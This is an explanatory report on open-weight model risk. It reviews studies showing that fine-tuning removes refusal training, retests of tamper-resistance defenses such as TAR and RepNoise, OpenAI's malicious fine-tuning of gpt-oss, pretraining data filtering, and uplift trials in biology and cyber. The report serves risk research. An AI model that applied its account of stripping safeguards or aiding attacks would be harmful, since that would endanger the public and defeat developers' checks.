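A developer can publish filters for harmful requests and answers along with the weights, but anyone running the model can switch them off (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). Other safeguards are part of the model itself, most commonly refusal training, which teaches a model to turn down harmful requests.

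A language model acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, when the developer trains it on a very large amount of text. Refusal training, which comes later and is much shorter, changes how the model responds to certain requests but leaves most of that knowledge in place. Anyone who has the weights can train the model further, which is called fine-tuning, and reverse that change. A company can even weaken the refusals by accident when it fine-tunes a model on its own documents.

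Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defense can only make them harder to remove. Researchers often measure that difficulty in fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues note in *TamperBench* (2026) that papers proposing a defense often report resistance to thousands of steps or more, while the best defenses that other teams have tested with attacks lasted only several hundred.

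Hossain and colleagues tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models. They scored the models' answers to harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that complied more fully, specifically and convincingly. They reported only results in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general test, because a model that has lost its abilities isn't much use to an attacker. Under the most effective tampering, every model scored above 0.74, including five with special defenses.

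These scores measure compliance, not the ability to help with a real attack. The 21 models also had at most 8 billion parameters each. Kimi K3 has 350 times as many, so altering it would take far more hardware.

### What prompting tests leave out

Many developers report how often their finished model refuses harmful prompts. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, measured this for GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 8, 2026) describes GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release three weeks earlier.

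In one test, CAISI asked GLM-5.2 for help with 30 hacking tasks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose. The model refused most of the requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals. The jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed.

In another test, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved turning a known software flaw into a working exploit. The model refused none of them. CAISI took this to suggest that the model's safeguards don't fully prevent it from helping with cyberattacks when a request isn't framed as overtly malicious.

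It isn't clear that GLM-5.2 should have refused those tasks, since a model that refused all such work would also hinder defenders. A maintainer may want an exploit to confirm that a flaw is real. In July 2026, Hugging Face's staff used GLM-5.2 to examine an intruder's commands because hosted models had refused to.

GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions about biology less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI ran the American models with the filters their developers run on their own servers. Those filters would not protect a downloaded copy, so the comparison doesn't show how an American model would behave if its developer published the weights.

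CAISI says its results are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because they cover only prompting and users can also remove an open model's refusals. A high refusal rate therefore describes only the unmodified model. CAISI did not test a copy with the refusals removed, which a determined attacker would have more reason to use.

### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

Before publishing the two gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI used malicious fine-tuning to make the more capable one, gpt-oss-120b, as dangerous as it could, then measured the result (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

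The researchers assumed an adversary with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data, and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This adversary could do a lot of extra training but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. To imitate it, they used OpenAI's most effective internal training methods, which few real attackers could match.

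OpenAI researchers first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing. Its refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general tests. The researchers then tried to increase its abilities in biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI self-improvement, the third area in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, because the model was not close to the High threshold there and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

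The researchers compared the modified model with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below the High threshold in both areas. For biology, they used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, so that refusals would not be mistaken for a lack of ability.

For biology, they trained gpt-oss on specialist data and on using a web browser. OpenAI's own four tests gave these results:

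| Test | What it covers | Modified gpt-oss compared with o3 | Modified gpt-oss compared with open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in publications | One point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
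| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnosing faults in unpublished protocols that experts had used themselves | Lower | Clearly higher |

Part of the improvement came from removing the refusals. The released model scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused to answer, while the modified model scored above the human expert baseline. The modified model still scored below the experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that.

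OpenAI also ran four tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. The modified model averaged about the same score as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access. The finding that gpt-oss stayed below o3 therefore depends on OpenAI's own tests, and the margin in biology was not large.

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which players break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. On professional-level challenges held back from training, the modified model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference could have been chance, and both scored below o3. Without hints, every model scored zero on five simulated computer networks that required a series of steps to break into.

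Removing refusals made no difference in these cybersecurity tests because the original gpt-oss never refused them. The model failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve three quarters of them. A well-funded attacker could afford this when searching a private copy of the software for flaws, but that many attempts on a live system would risk detection.

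OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss remained less capable than o3 even after malicious fine-tuning, and was therefore below the High threshold. It thought the release might increase the biological capabilities of open models, but only slightly. These findings contributed to its decision to release the model.

The researchers did not apply malicious fine-tuning to the rival open models, so they probably underestimated those models and overestimated what gpt-oss would add. But they may also have underestimated gpt-oss itself, because their training sets were small and included no real examples of previously unknown software flaws, their tools were simple, and they didn't retrain the model on the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. They also warned that a series of open releases could reach the High threshold even if each one added only a little.

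The comparison with o3 is also out of date. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. A leading open model today probably exceeds o3 before any malicious fine-tuning, so its developer would need other evidence to justify publishing it.

Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for ten of the most downloaded language models released between January and October 2025, one from each developer, and found that only OpenAI reported testing its model under tampering. Other developers may have run such tests without publishing them. Thinking Machines Lab has since reported a fine-tuning study of its Inkling models.

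### What METR reviewed

OpenAI had an interest in the outcome of its study, so it asked outside experts to examine the methods. One group was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. METR looked at whether OpenAI's experiments could show that a malicious actor would be able to raise gpt-oss-120b to the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity.

METR read an early draft of the study and a detailed description of the training data. OpenAI had first tried the method on another of its models, o4-mini, and METR also read transcripts from tests of that modified model. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk, called for better elicitation or more tests, and would take no more than 14 business days to carry out.

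METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. The urgent ones included more checks on ProtocolQA, training data closer to that test, and separate figures for failures caused by refusal and by lack of ability. METR focused particularly on ProtocolQA because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the expert baseline.

OpenAI said it had adopted nine of the recommendations. METR counted five of the six urgent ones as implemented and the sixth as partly addressed. The sixth asked OpenAI to state clearly what results would put a model in the High category. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or its reasoning. Outsiders can therefore see that gpt-oss scored below o3 on most of the tests, but not how far either model was from High.

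METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or judge whether OpenAI should publish the weights. It also wasn't asked about actors with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. Its example of such an actor was a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then publishes the new weights.

METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication. METR says this did not change its conclusions, though it removed, at OpenAI's request, a reference to differences between the draft and the published study.

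### Defenses that failed when others retested them

OpenAI's study assumed that attackers could remove the safeguards. Research on tamper resistance aims to develop safeguards that they can't remove. Two early attempts added training that was supposed to make dangerous abilities hard to recover.

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) presented a safeguard called TAR, tested it against 28 attacks, and reported that it resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. RepNoise's developers reported that a model with their safeguard still refused more than 90 percent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

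In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, first released in 2024, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested the RepNoise and TAR defenses. They used the developers' published models and only the kinds of attack that the developers claimed to resist. For RepNoise, they repeated the original test five times, each with the training examples in a different random order. At some settings, the worst of the five runs made the model almost as harmful as the undefended version. TAR also failed in repeated runs. Small changes to the software, the training settings or the format of the test questions could have similar effects.

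Qi and colleagues could reproduce the original results when they removed the randomness. But an attacker can try many times and needs only one success, so an average or a single run is a poor guide to security. Qi and colleagues compare a well-stated security claim to the rating on a safe, which means only that the safe will withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A claim about a model would similarly have to specify the attack and the amount of effort.

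*A Few Steps Further* (2026) extends the retesting to six defenses and focuses on how long the attacker trains the model. The attacker decides when to stop, so a defense that lasts 500 training steps stops only those who quit earlier, and few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Later defenses try to stop a model from learning dangerous material at all. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They used automatic filters to remove documents related to biological threats from the training data. The strictest filter removed 8 to 10 percent of the documents, including many harmless ones.

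The researchers tested the models on biology questions that are related to weapons but harmless in themselves. The filtered models did much worse on these than an unfiltered one, with no measurable loss on unrelated subjects. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of this training, more than ten times as much as the other defenses in the study. Fine-tuning on ordinary text had no effect on the filtered models' scores, but it quickly undid one of the other defenses.

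Filtering a model's training data does not stop it from using information that a user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues included a relevant scientific abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well. The researchers note that someone who can find the right document could also read it without a model. A model might still help a novice understand the document, but the study did not test that.

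The resistance was also cheap to overcome in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing needed to reverse the filtering would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable training data and knew how to fine-tune a model. O'Brien and colleagues think the data may be the real obstacle. They used a set of documents and test questions that cost other researchers more than $200,000 to create, and it was only a harmless substitute for dangerous material. Nobody knows how good or how large a dangerous dataset would have to be.

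Maiwald and colleagues filtered viral proteins out of the training data for protein-sequence models of up to 3 billion parameters. The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on other proteins but worse on viral proteins, and this loss was greater in larger models. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. The computing cost rose with model size but was only about $80 for the largest model. Filtering therefore gave little lasting protection against anyone who had the relevant data.

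*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compares filtering with unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after training. It uses medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material. In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, filtering was harder to undo than unlearning, but how much harder depended heavily on how the researchers filtered. Undoing the filtering took 13 times as much fine-tuning text when they had removed individual tokens, but only 1.5 times as much when they had removed whole documents.

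In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with training that suppresses the unwanted knowledge during pretraining. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. However, this result comes from a small model, and no outside team has yet reported attacking the method. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) retested the *Deep Ignorance* models and found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear, which suggests that missing knowledge alone doesn't guarantee slow relearning.

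Less thorough filtering may do very little. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology text out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model with similar general abilities whose biology data had not been halved.

Filtering can remove specialized facts that appear in a small share of documents, but it has not reliably prevented general behavior such as producing toxic text or complying with harmful requests. For cybersecurity, Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit offensive skills without damaging closely related defensive skills.

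### What the cost of removal tells a developer

When every available safeguard is easy to remove, ease of removal can't help a developer decide which models to release, because a harmless model and a very dangerous one would get the same result. It does mean the developer should judge each model by what it can do without safeguards. OpenAI's study did this, and OpenAI's decision depended on the abilities that remained after the model's refusals were removed.

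When assessing marginal risk, a developer should likewise remove the safeguards from its own model and its rivals' models before comparing them.

Daniel Commey's analysis distinguishes publishing with default safeguards from publishing with minimal restrictions. The more easily people can get a copy without safeguards, the less these two policies differ in practice. They may still differ for casual users who never look for an altered copy, but none of these studies measures how many would-be attackers give up when a model refuses.

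Once one person removes a model's safeguards and shares the result, others can use it without repeating the work. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards. If someone spends $80 on removal and 1,000 people download the altered model, the cost is 8 cents per person. If removal takes $50,000 of specialist data, the cost is $50 per person. A safeguard that is expensive to remove therefore protects well only if those who can afford to remove it are unlikely to share the altered model.

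The indicator is informative when some safeguards are harder to remove than others. Suppose two models are safeguarded by lacking certain knowledge, and would be equally dangerous if they had it. Anyone with $80 can restore that knowledge in the first model, but restoring it in the second requires a dataset that only a few specialists could assemble. Releasing the second model would enable fewer attackers, at least until someone shared a restored copy. A developer could count this somewhat in favor of release, provided that outside teams had tried to break the safeguard with increasing budgets and published the resources they needed.

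A safeguard that is hard to remove is most useful in the first open model to reach a dangerous ability, and it becomes less useful once another developer releases an equivalent model without such a safeguard.

Even a safeguard that nobody could remove could restrict defenders as well as attackers. A model with no knowledge of dangerous viruses, for example, would be less useful to vaccine researchers. To judge whether a model favors attackers, a developer would therefore also need to know how much defenders gain from its abilities and how quickly they can use them.

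## Trials of whether AI helps novices do dangerous tasks

A developer that judges its model without safeguards has to find out how much the model would help someone who wants to do harm. Uplift trials measure this by comparing people who have a model with people who don't. Novices with AI have done much better than novices without it on written and computer-based biology tasks, but in the largest laboratory trial, those with AI did not finish the work more often. Nearly all the trials used closed models, and none included a defender.

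### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about, such as novices with no laboratory training. They randomly assign each person to a group with internet access and an AI model or to a control group with only internet access. If people chose their own group, the most motivated might choose AI, and researchers could not tell whether the model or motivation had helped. The control group has internet access because an attacker would too, so a model that only repeats what a search engine would have found gives no uplift.

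Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they choose a harmless task that needs similar skills. They score each volunteer either on whether they finished or with points for each part done correctly. In a careful trial, the researchers announce the main outcome measure in advance so that they can't pick whichever one looks best afterwards, and the scorers don't know which volunteers had access to the model.

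A trial also needs enough participants. Its statistical power is the chance that it will detect a real effect of a given size. Power is low when few people succeed in either group. If one of 20 people succeeds without a model and three of 20 succeed with it, the success rate has tripled, but a difference of two people could easily be due to chance.

### The planning studies of 2024

In the best-known early trials, participants only wrote plans. In a 2024 study by the research organization RAND, 36 people with varying levels of expertise planned fictional biological attacks. Those with an AI model and the internet did not produce significantly better plans than those with only the internet. Scores were slightly lower with one of the two models tested and slightly higher with the other. The participants used public versions of the models, which often refused to help.

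The same year, OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant. OpenAI gave the biologists a research version with fewer refusals, so refusals don't explain the biologists' result, though they might explain RAND's.

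### 153 novices in a laboratory

A novice with a written plan may still be far from able to complete the experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of novices in a physical laboratory. The research organization Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025.

The 153 participants had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Each worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The laboratory was fully equipped, but the staff taught only safety. Participants had to work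 out which equipment and materials to use themselves.

Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the random assignment. Then 77 people could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off. The models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 at the start, and GPT-5 for the last two weeks. The other 76 people had only the internet, and staff blocked AI tools on their devices and on the network.

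The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with five people without it (6.6 percent).

The secondary results slightly favored the AI group, which had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, a significant difference (P = 0.025). But the researchers made several such comparisons, which raises the odds that one of them looks significant by chance. Leaving out people who dropped out can also undo some of the balance that random assignment creates.

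The AI group also finished cell culture about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These results aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. Still, they suggest that the models helped people start the tasks and get further, even if few finished.

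Participants with AI and those without it both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Participants who used the models most did no better at cell culture than those who used them least.

### What the null result rules out

"No significant difference" can mean that a model doesn't help, or that the trial was too small to show whether it does. The confidence interval, which gives the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, helps distinguish the two. Hong and colleagues report risk ratios, which are the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it, so a ratio of 1 means no effect.

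| What the ratio measures | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the three central tasks, from the raw counts | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Completing the three central tasks, from a statistical model that pools evidence across tasks | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 |
| Succeeding at a typical task of this kind, from the same statistical model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The raw counts are consistent with AI either lowering or raising novices' success rate. If 6.6 percent succeed without AI, the interval for success with it runs from about 1.6 to 17 percent. The researchers had planned for much higher rates, 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the control group's actual rate, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent.

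The pooled estimates use more of the data and point to a modest benefit. They also depend on more assumptions, and the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished. Under this analysis, the probability that AI helps on a typical task is about 86 percent, and an effect larger than 2.6-fold is unlikely.

The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks. But its 153 participants were too few to provide good evidence against a doubling of a small success rate, so a developer cannot conclude from the result that the models gave no uplift.

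The setting could also have made the result overstate or understate the real danger. The participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into a single project, all of which a real attacker would have to do. But they had only eight weeks, could not study in the evenings and had no tools built specially for the work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate.

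### Wrong advice from the models

Some people thought the trial confirmed that laboratory work depends on hands-on skill that nobody can pick up from text, while others thought the models of 2025 weren't good enough. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes a reanalysis by RAND and SecureBio that at least partly supports the second explanation.

A later analysis examined the DNA assembly task, which begins with a planning step that people can do entirely on a computer. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as getting the planning right, of whom 12 (21 percent) succeeded in the laboratory. That count was based on what people had requested from the stockroom, and many had requested several options, including wrong ones. The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan in their last attempt, and 12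 of those 29 (41 percent) succeeded. The original count had therefore made some planning failures look like failures of practical skill.

This doesn't show that the other people would have succeeded with better advice, because those who planned correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. But in the transcripts, the models often gave wrong advice, and 2026 models no longer make some of those mistakes. It is therefore harder than the headline result suggests to tell from this trial how much a lack of practical skill limits an attacker.

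Other laboratory evidence is more limited. In the pilot study *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein, using either an AI model or only the internet. Ten people took part, too few to detect any effect that wasn't very large.

The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report* is more positive. It states that in AISI's internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The report gives no figures for these studies, and the link between use and success conflicts with what Hong and colleagues saw in cell culture. The link also doesn't show that using the model caused the success, since people whose experiments are going well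 may keep asking it questions.

### Tasks on paper and on a computer

Uplift is much larger on written tasks than on hands-on laboratory work. AISI asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those with a model as for those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

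*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found an effect of similar size across eight sets of biology problems, from multiple-choice questions to programming tasks. Access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent. Novices could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

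The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they grow faster than the success rate. Accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.5. The same caution applies to AISI's figure of 4.7.

Novices with AI scored higher than experts without it on three of the four problem sets that experts had also attempted. On a test of practical virology, for example, novices with AI averaged 27.7 percent, experts 22.2 percent, and novices without AI 5.1 percent. However, the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and answering hard questions is a small part of their work.

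Models alone often scored higher than novices using AI. On one set of molecular biology questions, novices with AI averaged 25.3 percent, while the best model alone averaged 49.2 percent. The novices were rejecting the models' good answers or introducing errors into them. A model's test score can therefore overstate how much it helps a novice, but the gap could close if users learn to trust the model more.

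The exception was a virology design task, in which the group with AI did slightly worse than the group without it. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper that contained the key method, and they suspect this removed the need to search for it, which is something models do well. This hints that AI helps novices by finding relevant papers, but the result is weak because the researchers also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

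The trial has other weaknesses. Only 57 people took part, and ten of them answered most of the written questions, so the result depends heavily on a few people. Those ten also alternated in a fixed order between having a model and not having one. The evidence for a large effect is still convincing, since AISI also found one with a different task.

### Trials in developers' own reports

Developers rarely publish uplift trials. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven leading companies and lists a trial only for Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Zhang and colleagues report that the uplift in Anthropic's trials contributed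 to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

Anthropic published two more trials in April 2026 in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports the tests Anthropic ran on the model. The participants in both trials were biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons, so the results provide little evidence about novices.

In one trial, participants had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would ruin the procedure.

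| Group | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 people | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone as an agent | 5 runs | 4.0 |

People with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than a control group of six who had only the internet. The best protocol still had two critical failures, and Anthropic had said beforehand that it would consider an average below 1.8 notable. The table also shows that such small trials are noisy. The group with Opus 4.6 did worse than the group with the older Opus 4.5, possibly because it had to fit the work into three days instead of four.

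In the other trial, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Outside experts found serious gaps in every plan and noted that the model sometimes developed unworkable ideas without challenging them. Anthropic compared the results with those of earlier models but does not describe a comparison group that used only the internet. The trial therefore tested whether people with the model could produce a workable plan, but could not measure how much the model helped.

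### A cyber trial that agents overtook

RAND ran the only large randomized trial in cybersecurity so far, for AISI, between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 157 participants ranged from novices to people with technical backgrounds, all below the level of an expert attacker. Half could use AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each participant tried to break into deliberately vulnerable systems through three chains of challenges.

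AI had little measurable effect on whether participants completed the attack chains. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which the researchers interpret as a sign that AI helped them get started rather than complete the whole attack. The biology laboratory trial had a similar result.

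Refusals also hindered the participants who had AI. Half of them had a request refused, and 40 percent of that half had to follow up three or more times.

A few months later the same team gave the challenges to an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Code. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that it solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the trial had up to eight hours. The person running the agent used simple prompts with no real cybersecurity knowledge and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

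This second study had no control group and no random assignment, so it isn't an uplift trial, but one was hardly needed. Researchers need human participants when a model only gives advice, because the advice is useful only if the user understands and follows it. When an agent does the whole task, a novice who can install it will succeed about as often as the agent does on its own. In cybersecurity, developers can therefore now learn much of what they used to learn from an uplift trial by testing the agent directly. This doesn't carry over to biology, where a person still has to do the laboratory work.

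### Closed models standing in for open ones

All the models named in the large trials were closed. Hong and colleagues blocked all models except those from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The main trials of an open model come from Meta, which tested Llama 3 405B in 2024 before publishing its weights. In Meta's cyber trial, 62 employees tried one hacking challenge without the model and then another with it, and the model made no significant difference. Meta also reported no significant uplift when pairs of people planned fictional chemical or biological attacks. Llama 3 is weak by today's standards, so these results provide little evidence about a current release.

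A developer of an open model can apply a trial result from a closed model only by assuming that the two would help people equally. Similar scores on general tests don't establish this, because the open model might be better at programming and worse at reading a photograph of a laboratory dish. Novices also use closed models through polished products with built-in search and image upload, while someone using a large open model has to run it themselves or find a company that does.

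Other differences make the closed-model result an underestimate. Users of an open model can remove its refusals, which slowed half of the AI users in RAND's cyber trial. They can also train it further on specialist material. The trials also used older models, and GLM-5.2, which roughly matches GPT-5.2, is probably already stronger than any model that the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial used.

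The control group is a bigger problem. Comparing a model's users with people who have only the internet measures how much the model adds to a world without AI. That suits a capability threshold with a fixed baseline, like OpenAI's, but it doesn't measure marginal risk, because attackers can already download other models. To measure what a new release would add, researchers would have to give the control group the best open model already available. If people with the new model then did no better, the release would add little, even if both groups did much better than people with only the internet. Anthropic's virology trial came closest to this design by comparing people using successive Claude models, but all of those models were closed.

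### Whom to test

James Zhang argues that evaluators are usually vague about what kind of attacker their trials represent, and proposes that they describe the attacker in advance by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. Hong and colleagues tested people with little knowledge and no collaborators, but with free use of a well-stocked laboratory for eight weeks, a combination few real attackers would have.

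Novices are worth testing because there are so many of them. Until now, a lack of expertise has kept nearly all of them from doing serious biological harm, and a model that supplied it would greatly increase the number of people capable of such harm. Novices are also easier to recruit for a trial than virologists, and any effect should be easier to see in people who start with no expertise.

Critics argue that novices are so far from succeeding that even a large uplift would leave them unable to succeed. A biology graduate or a small team with some training might need help with only one or two steps. They can also ask a model better questions and spot its wrong answers. If so, models will make semi-skilled people dangerous before they make novices dangerous, and evaluators who rely on trials of novices will notice the danger too late.

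The evidence is mixed on whether novices or experts gain more from AI. In OpenAI's 2024 study the biologists gained more than the students, but neither gain was significant. In RAND's cyber trial the novices seemed to gain more. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) instead reports that in a hacking contest where 120 of 1,078 teams used AI agents, experienced teams became much more productive and weaker teams did worse. But the teams had decided for themselves whether to use AI. Several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic thought it helped most where the user knew least, and one pointed out that people are also worst at noticing errors in subjects they don't know.

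Whether novices or trained people are the greater concern also depends on how many in each group would try and how likely they would be to succeed without the model. Suppose a model makes everyone 1.4 times as likely to succeed. If 1,000 trained people try and their success rate rises from 5 to 7 percent, the model adds 20 successes. If 100,000 novices try and their rate rises from 0.01 to 0.014 percent, it adds four. But if the novices had started at 0.1 percent, it would add 40, and they would be the greater concern. These numbers are invented, and no uplift trial measures the real ones.

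It would make sense to test both novices and skilled people before deciding whether to release model weights, since both would get the model. There is less evidence about skilled people, because the published laboratory trials all used novices. Nobody has shown in a controlled trial how much a model helps a trained biologist with laboratory work.

### A trial with no defender

Trials like these would not show that a capability favors attackers, even if they found large, undisputed uplift for both novices and experts, because participants attempted a difficult task with nobody trying to stop them. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own results, noting that AI may also be strengthening defenders and that a test with only an attacker does not measure this. They recommend tests in which people actively defend the systems under attack.

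A trial to measure whether a capability favors attackers or defenders would need to vary both sides' access to the model. Suppose attackers break into 20 of 100 systems when neither side has the model and 40 when only attackers have it. An ordinary uplift trial would measure a doubling in attackers' success. With that same uplift, the capability could still favor either side: attackers if they break into 25 systems when both sides have the model, or defenders if they break into 15. Only the comparison between neither side having the model and both sides having it resembles an open release, and none of the trials described here made that comparison.

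In biology, it is hard to define the defender's side of such a trial. Those who would counter an attack include companies that screen DNA orders, public health agencies and vaccine developers, and their work can take months or years. The skills also have ordinary uses. The participants in Hong and colleagues' trial were mostly students learning to grow cells, and a university would benefit if AI taught them to do it six days sooner.

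Uplift is more worrying in biology than in software, where defenders can usually send out a fix much sooner. This comparison relies on what is known about defenses, which a developer can't learn from the trial.

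## How far laboratory work limits biological attacks

Making a biological weapon takes laboratory work as well as information. Many specialists think the difficulty of this work stops attackers more than a lack of information does. If they are right, a developer could publish a model that does well on biology tests without adding much danger. The evidence supports a weaker claim, that most novices still fail at the laboratory work but models can now give some of the help that used to require an experienced colleague.

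### Skill that people learn by practice

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. For example, reading a recipe does not teach a baker to feel when dough is ready.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University has made the main historical case that the need for tacit knowledge limits weapons programs. *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012) examines how knowledge spreads, or fails to spread, inside such programs. For her later book of the same name, she interviewed former American and Soviet weapons scientists and studied archives. She found that developing these weapons was slow and expensive, and rarely produced what its backers expected, however much they spent. Living organisms behave unpredictably because they are sensitive to their surroundings and to handling, so working with them requires specialized experience.

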